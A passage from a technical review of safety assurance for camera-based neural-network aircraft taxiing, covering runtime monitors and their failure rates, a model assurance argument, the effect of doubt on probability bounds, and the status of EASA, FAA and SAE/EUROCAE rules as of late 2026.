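| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, and helps determine when the system resumes normal taxiing after an intervention. One program selects the offset estimate with the highest confidence. A second program then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Software generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

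The demonstrations used networks that were deliberately trained poorly. One was trained only on morning images and used to taxi at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and used to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened and maintained safety both times. These results show that the architecture can work against large, obvious defects, but they don't give a value for $m$ or $\ell$, because a monitor with a high miss rate could still intervene successfully a few times.

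The monitors are also less independent than the table suggests. A constant velocity error of 5 cm/s would shift the satellite monitor's offset by 3 m in a minute, so the system uses the computer-vision estimate to reset it. The inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the vision monitor mistakes a side marking for the centreline, as TaxiNet did in other tests, its error can spread to both. The proof of the selector does not cover this, because it concerns the decision logic, not the accuracy of the sensors. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) note in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* that the published work gives few details of how the system checks the video used by the vision monitor.

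Cofer raises the more basic question of whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. A satellite-based monitor for taxiing is probably easier to verify. But if it were accurate and available enough to steer by at all times, the aircraft would hardly need the network.

He and Schumann add a second network to this kind of architecture. Their monitor checks rules about how the system's signals change over time. If the active network performs poorly, the monitor checks whether the other would do better in the current conditions, and it switches to a conventional fallback only if neither is adequate. Further rules prevent rapid switching back and forth, and a gradual handover avoids a sudden change in steering. This design could reduce false stops, but it helps less with failures that affect both networks, because both use camera images.

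### A monitor trained on system failures

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* trains a monitor to recognise images that lead to the aircraft leaving the runway, whereas most monitors look for signs that the network's estimate is wrong. The researchers first calculated the positions and headings from which the simulated aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds. They labelled every image taken at these positions and headings as unsafe, whether or not the network's estimate was accurate, and all other images as safe.

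These labels differed substantially from ones based on the network's error. In some states the aircraft recovered from a large error, and in others a small error led it off the runway. Disagreement among five versions of the network was no better as a warning, because the five sometimes gave the same wrong answer and sometimes gave different answers when the aircraft was in no danger.

The researchers trained an image classifier on 240,000 morning and night images from three runways. They used conformal prediction, calibrated only on unsafe images, to choose a threshold at which the classifier should recognise 99.5% of unsafe images. All the tests were in the evening, on these three runways and two new ones, so conformal prediction's guarantee did not strictly apply. The classifier recognised between 98.1% and 99.9% of the unsafe images, and missed the 99.5% target in five of the ten combinations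 of runway and cloud.

Average accuracy over safe and unsafe images was 90%, down from 94% with an ordinary threshold. At San Francisco it was only about 71%. The classifier missed almost no unsafe images there, so nearly all its errors were false alarms, which made up more than a quarter of all images. A monitor can therefore keep its guaranteed detection rate on a new runway but raise too many false alarms to be usable.

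Many of the classifier's mistakes were on images near the edge of the unsafe set, where an image that leads to a failure can look almost identical to one that does not. A drifting aircraft has to cross this edge before it reaches the more obviously dangerous states, so the classifier is least reliable when an alarm would leave the most time to act.

The researchers connected the classifier to a fallback that reduced the speed by 0.01 m/s for each unsafe image. This shrank the unsafe set from 25.75% to 14.83% of the states they considered. These percentages are not probabilities of a departure, because a taxiing aircraft rarely visits most of those states. The braking was so gentle that, at the complete system's rate of 25 images a second, the aircraft would take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. A stronger brake might make many of the remaining unsafe states safe, though some are too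 close to the edge for any brake to help.

### Landing images and flight tests

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors on a network that finds the runway in synthetic landing images. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operating domain. The second checks that the image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges are within the range of the training images. The third compares values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections, much like the neuron-based guard for TaxiNet.

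Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

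The three monitors together caught almost half the errors but also rejected 41% of all images, so the images they accepted were only slightly more reliable than before. The first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of such systems is still too low for safety-critical use.

They also degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor of its internal values caught only about 6% of these errors. This shows directly that a monitor that relies on the network's own calculations can fail when those calculations do. The image-property monitor caught all of the errors, but only by rejecting every image. Even with the weakest noise, it rejected practically every image, including the two-thirds that the network processed correctly.

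Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested a similar monitor in real flights instead of simulation. A drone stood in for an air taxi, and a network searched the landing site for people, represented by puppets. The monitor checked that the drone was between 20 and 50 m high, flew at no more than 10 m/s, kept its camera within 10 degrees of its normal angle and stayed inside a set area. It also checked the same four image properties. Torens and colleagues report that the results indicate a benefit for both performance and safety. The flights took place in daylight and good weather over one airfield, and the network did not steer the drone. The tests are therefore evidence that monitoring in flight is practical, but they provide no values of $c$, $m$ or $\ell$ for an aircraft that taxis by camera.

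## Writing and reviewing the argument

An assurance case for the taxiing aircraft has to combine the error measurements, the offset calculation and the monitor's test results into one argument. Suppose the top claim is still that, within its operating domain, the aircraft strays more than 2 m from the centreline in at most 1 taxi in 1,000. The numbers in the following argument are invented.

### A model argument

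| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Component: in each band of offset, heading and light, the bias, spread and persistence of the estimation error lie within stated ranges | Errors recorded in sequence while the network steers, with each taxi counted as one sample | The reference measurement of the true offset is accurate; the aircraft in service has the same camera and network |
| Propagation: if the errors lie within those ranges, the aircraft would pass 2 m in at most 1 taxi in 1,000 without a monitor | A closed-loop model, checked against taxis that the developer did not use to build it | Wind, tyre grip and steering delay stay within the modelled limits; the model includes every lasting cause of error |
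| Data: the recorded taxis represent the taxis that the aircraft will make in service | A comparison of runways, light, markings and starting positions with operating records | The crew keeps to the operating domain; markings do not fade between inspections |
| Monitoring: in at least nine out of ten taxis in which the aircraft would pass 2 m, the monitor stops it first | Trials with failures like those of the final network, including the braking distance | Whatever misleads the network does not also mislead the monitor; braking does not itself carry the aircraft past 2 m |

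If all four claims are true, the aircraft passes 2 m in at most $10^{-3} \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$ of its taxis. This is a tenth of the target, and the rest covers the possibility that one of the claims is false.

Asaadi and colleagues note that such arguments mix deductive and inductive reasoning. Here, the multiplication is deductive, but most of the doubt comes from the inductive step of generalizing from a few thousand recorded taxis to all future ones. The target also needs a justification. Dong and colleagues suggest using established principles of acceptable risk, such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall as a human or a system without machine learning.

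In automated driving, Salay and colleagues wrote a template for the same kind of argument because safety cases existed for whole vehicles and for perception software, but nothing connected the two. The template connects them deductively, so a component that meets its limits on dangerous error sequences also meets the vehicle's requirement.

In 2019, Simon Burton and colleagues started from the component, examining what test results for a pedestrian detector contribute to a safety argument. According to Pai, this line of work led to a contract under which the network must reach a stated performance whenever its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. Such a contract would help the taxiing argument because the developer would have to use the same error ranges in the component and propagation claims. Pai objects that the work on pedestrian detection does not explain how to derive the required performance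 from the safety target. Salay and colleagues come closer to doing so.

### Where the claims fail to fit together

A developer who assembles evidence from separate studies can easily end up with four claims that look like those in the table but do not support the top claim.

**Limits.** In testing their Bayesian model, Asaadi and colleagues counted breaches of the 2 m limit that had already happened. Such results could support a claim about the pavement edge, but not the monitoring claim in the table, which requires the aircraft to stop before it reaches 2 m.

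**Exposure.** A probability of 1 in 1,000 per taxi allows up to 2 in 1,000 per flight, because the aircraft normally taxis twice. Network error rates and monitor detection rates are often per image, so the argument should include the unit of every number and a justification for each conversion.

**Averages.** Suppose the developer tests the monitor on failures of which 10% occur in glare. The monitor misses 60% of the failures in glare and 4.4% of the others, so its average miss rate is 10%, as the argument requires. But if glare causes half the failures in service, the monitor will miss 32% of all failures in service, and the calculated probability will rise from $10^{-4}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$. The argument should therefore use the monitor's miss rate in the conditions that make the network fail.

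**Simulated data.** A developer might record the network's errors in a simulator, build a Markov model from them, and check the model against more runs in the same simulator. Agreement would show that the model reproduces the simulator. But if the simulator draws worn paint too clearly, the prediction and the check will both be too optimistic. Most published closed-loop taxiing tests used simulators, so an argument based on them has little support for its data claim.

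### The effect of doubt

Suppose a model gives a probability $y$ of passing the limit, and there is a probability $x$ that the model is invalid. An assessor who knows nothing about the invalid case has to assume that the aircraft always passes the limit in that case:

$$P \;\le\; (1-x)\,y + x .$$

For $y = 10^{-4}$ and $x = 1\%$, the bound is 1.01%, about a hundred times the model's figure, $y$. Reducing $y$ to $10^{-6}$ would lower the bound only to 1.00%.

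Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright drew attention to this problem in 2007. To support a claim of $10^{-3}$ with a calculated figure of $10^{-4}$, the assessor must be 99.91% sure of the calculation, which leaves a permitted doubt of 0.09%. The chance that at least one of the four claims is false is at most the sum of their separate doubts, even if the doubts are related. Dividing the permitted doubt equally among the claims allows each only about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being false. For the pavement edge, with a target of $10^{-5}$ and a calculated figure of $10^{-6}$, the permitted doubt for the whole argument is about 1 in 110,000.

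A fairly small number of extra tests can reduce the statistical part of the doubt. To support the nine-out-of-ten monitoring claim with 95% confidence, the monitor must stop 29 independent failures without missing one. To reduce the doubt to 1 in 4,400, it must stop 80 without a miss. But no number of trials will support the claim if they use the wrong kinds of failure.

The bound improves greatly if the assessor knows something about the invalid case. Suppose the aircraft completes $n$ independent taxis in service conditions without passing 2 m. If the model is invalid and the true probability is $q$ per taxi, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the invalid case then adds at most

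$$\frac{x\,q\,(1-q)^n}{(1-x)(1-y)^n}$$

to the probability of passing 2 m in the next taxi. If $q$ is small, the invalid case does little harm, and if $q$ is large, the test would probably have revealed it. The worst value is $q = 1/(n+1)$.

| What the assessor knows about the invalid case | Bound for the next taxi |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% |
| It affects only conditions that occur in 5% of taxis | 0.06% |
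| The aircraft has completed 30 taxis without passing 2 m | 0.022% |
| The aircraft has completed 300 taxis without passing 2 m | 0.011% |

Thirty taxis therefore reduce the bound by a factor of 45, bringing it well within the target of 0.1%. Without other evidence, it would take 3,000 taxis to support that target with 95% confidence. Thirty are enough here because the assessor was already 99% sure of the model, and that belief needs its own justification.

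The test taxis must also include the conditions that cause the doubt. Thirty taxis in June provide no evidence about how the system performs in low winter sun. The bound is also an average over what the assessor believes possible. After 300 successful taxis, there could still be a 0.4% chance that every aircraft of this type goes past 2 m about once in 300 taxis. A regulator approving a large fleet may not accept that chance, even though the average meets the target.

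### Whether to put a number on confidence

The 1% doubt about the model is a judgement, and safety engineers disagree about whether to express such judgements as numbers.

Bayesian methods assign a probability to each claim and use these probabilities to calculate that of the top claim. If an assessor is 99% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all of them are true is at least 96%. A Bayesian network can also represent a shared weakness, such as a simulator fault that would undermine both the component and propagation claims.

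Subjective logic separates lack of evidence from evidence against a claim by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, the uncertainty after $n$ trials is $2/(n+2)$, and a base rate, the probability assumed before any evidence, determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. After 3,000 taxis without a breach, the uncertainty is 0.067%. If the base rate for a taxi without a breach is 50%, the estimated probability of a breach is about 1 in 3,000. If the base rate is 99.9%, the estimate is 1 in 1.5 million. The evidence is the same in both cases, so at very low probabilities the result depends mainly on the assumed base rate.

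In 2024, Burton, Herd and Zacchi used subjective logic to evaluate whether a network satisfies its safety contract. According to Pai, they propose that such evaluations could help set the network's performance targets but do not explain how.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published the best-known criticism of these methods in 2017. They reviewed 12 proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance argument, most of them based on Bayesian networks or on theories of evidence related to subjective logic. They changed the proposers' own examples and showed that the methods could give implausible results. They also found little evidence that any of the methods could be trusted in practice, because the proposers had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment.

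Suppose a method calculates confidence in an argument by averaging the support for ten equally weighted pieces of evidence. If nine are perfect but the tenth shows that the test data came from the wrong airport, the method gives 90% confidence even though the argument no longer holds.

Asaadi and colleagues, one of the groups working on taxiing, have also changed their approach. They explain that their earlier work derived a confidence calculation from the structure of the argument. In 2019 they instead used the argument mainly to break the system claim into smaller claims, and applied probability to measurable quantities such as the estimation error.

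Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby give numbers a secondary role in Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. They want each step of the argument to be deductive as far as possible, and any extra condition must be stated as a claim with its own support. Reviewers search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or step might be wrong, and record how the developer resolved each one. The argument is good enough when no credible new information would change the decision. Assessors may then calculate probabilities, but a high probability does not make up for a logical gap in the argument. Assessors judge any remaining doubts by the risk those doubts carry.

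For the taxiing argument, one defeater would be "worn paint could mislead the network for ten seconds at a time". The developer could resolve it with recordings from worn taxiways or by excluding those taxiways from the operating domain. Recording this defeater is more useful than lowering the confidence in the component claim from 99% to 98%, because the developer then knows what to do. But reviewers can only list the defeaters they think of, so a list with no unresolved entries may only mean that they missed some.

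These objections concern the 1% doubt, which no test measures directly. They don't apply to the 1 in 1,000 in the top claim, which is a frequency that enough taxis could confirm or refute. A rough value for the doubt is still useful for deciding what to do next. A developer who cannot defend a doubt below 0.09% gains almost nothing by refining the $10^{-4}$ and should run direct tests instead. The same rough value is much weaker as grounds for approving an aircraft.

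### Whether software can have a failure probability

To combine the network's errors with steering and brake failures, the developer needs a probability for each. Aviation engineers routinely calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for software. Pai explains that the established guidance for airborne software, DO-178C, deliberately avoids them. It requires developers to find and correct errors through a disciplined process, whose rigour depends on how severe a failure would be. The levels of rigour run from A for catastrophic failures, through B for hazardous and C for major ones, to D for minor ones.

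This approach is reasonable because software does not wear out and always gives the same output for the same input and state. Testing also cannot come close to showing that the lowest targets are met.

However, the process relies on features that a neural network lacks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that engineers cannot trace a network's individual weights to requirements. Software testers normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but a single image can exercise every neuron in a network. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning also states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

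Pai accepts that a trained network is deterministic, and locates the randomness in its inputs. If input $x$ occurs with probability $\Pr(x)$, the failure probability is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x\ \text{wrong}} \Pr(x).$$

For example, a network might misread every image with a shadow across the centreline and no others. If 2% of images in service have such a shadow, the failure probability is 2% per image. At an airport where 10% of images have one, it is 10%. The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its operating domain, and it needs a new estimate when the domain changes. Pai concludes that this probability can be used in a fault tree.

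The same reasoning applies to any program with a bug that only some inputs trigger. In practice, though, developers normally fix a known bug, whereas they accept that a network will be wrong on a measurable share of its inputs. Leaving that share out of the safety assessment would amount to treating it as zero.

The correct entry in the fault tree for a steering system is the probability per taxi that the network's errors, acting through the steering, take the aircraft past its limit. A per-image error rate does not belong there, because a single error rarely takes the aircraft past the limit. The probability per taxi comes from the propagation model, so any doubts about the model also apply to the fault tree.

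The committee drafting the new machine-learning standard combines both views. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the draft, describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the network meets its performance requirement. A detector that misses the sign in 10% of images would be correct under a requirement that allows 10%. But an assessor could not tell from the label "correct" how often the aircraft misses a sign, so the system safety assessment would still need a probability.

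### What regulators ask for

In early December 2026, the European rules and the joint industry standard are still drafts, and the FAA deals with applications case by case.

**EASA.** The agency published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, which would probably include a taxiing function that steers while a pilot supervises. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Comments on it closed in August.

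EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that evidence about an AI system needs "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment", and suggested that regulators ask applicants how they have made that link. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's earlier guidance also requires applicants to give a quantified bound on how well the network generalises to new data. For taxiing, such a bound would support the component claim but not the propagation claim. Pai criticised the March 2024 guidance for not explaining how to derive a network's performance requirement from a safety target.

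The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee's first ballot on ARP6983 / ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026, six months later than the committee planned in 2025. A companion document on use cases has a target date of June 2027.

The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in service, and only up to level C. The severity rating of a taxiway excursion could therefore determine whether the standard applies. CATA's minimum rating of major for a slow excursion corresponds to level C. If the rating were hazardous, as under the older FAA policy, a steering network would generally need level B and fall outside the standard. EASA has also said it will not accept level A or B at first. According to the committee's slides,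 the developer must set performance and data requirements at the system level, but the slides include no method for calculating a network's error threshold from a probability per flight.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft standard's emphasis on the development process and would prefer more attention to the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data, and then to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. Such requirements are closer to the component claim than a process requirement would be, but the applicant still has to show how the expected error affects the aircraft. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed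 no draft policies at the end of September 2026.

The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on a means of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The case shows that an applicant can get a network through the existing process, but it offers little guidance for taxiing, where the network's output steers the aircraft directly.

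### Questions for a reviewer

- What limit, exposure, probability and operating domain does the top claim state, and does every supporting claim use the same ones?
- Where on the aircraft did the developer measure the offset, and which wheel would leave the pavement first?
- Did the developer record the errors in sequence, with the final network and controller steering the aircraft?
- How many independent taxis, as opposed to images, support each number?
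- Which rates are averages, and what is the result in the worst condition that the operating domain allows?
- What happens in the calculation if the network makes the same error for ten seconds?
- Which evidence comes from simulation, what real measurements support it, and do several pieces of evidence depend on the same simulator?
- If the propagation model is wrong, what evidence limits the probability of a breach?
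- What could mislead both the network and the monitor, and does the monitor act early enough for the aircraft to stop?
- Which tests must the developer repeat after retraining the network, changing the controller or adding an airport?
- What observation in service would show that the claim is false, who is looking for it, and who can stop operations?
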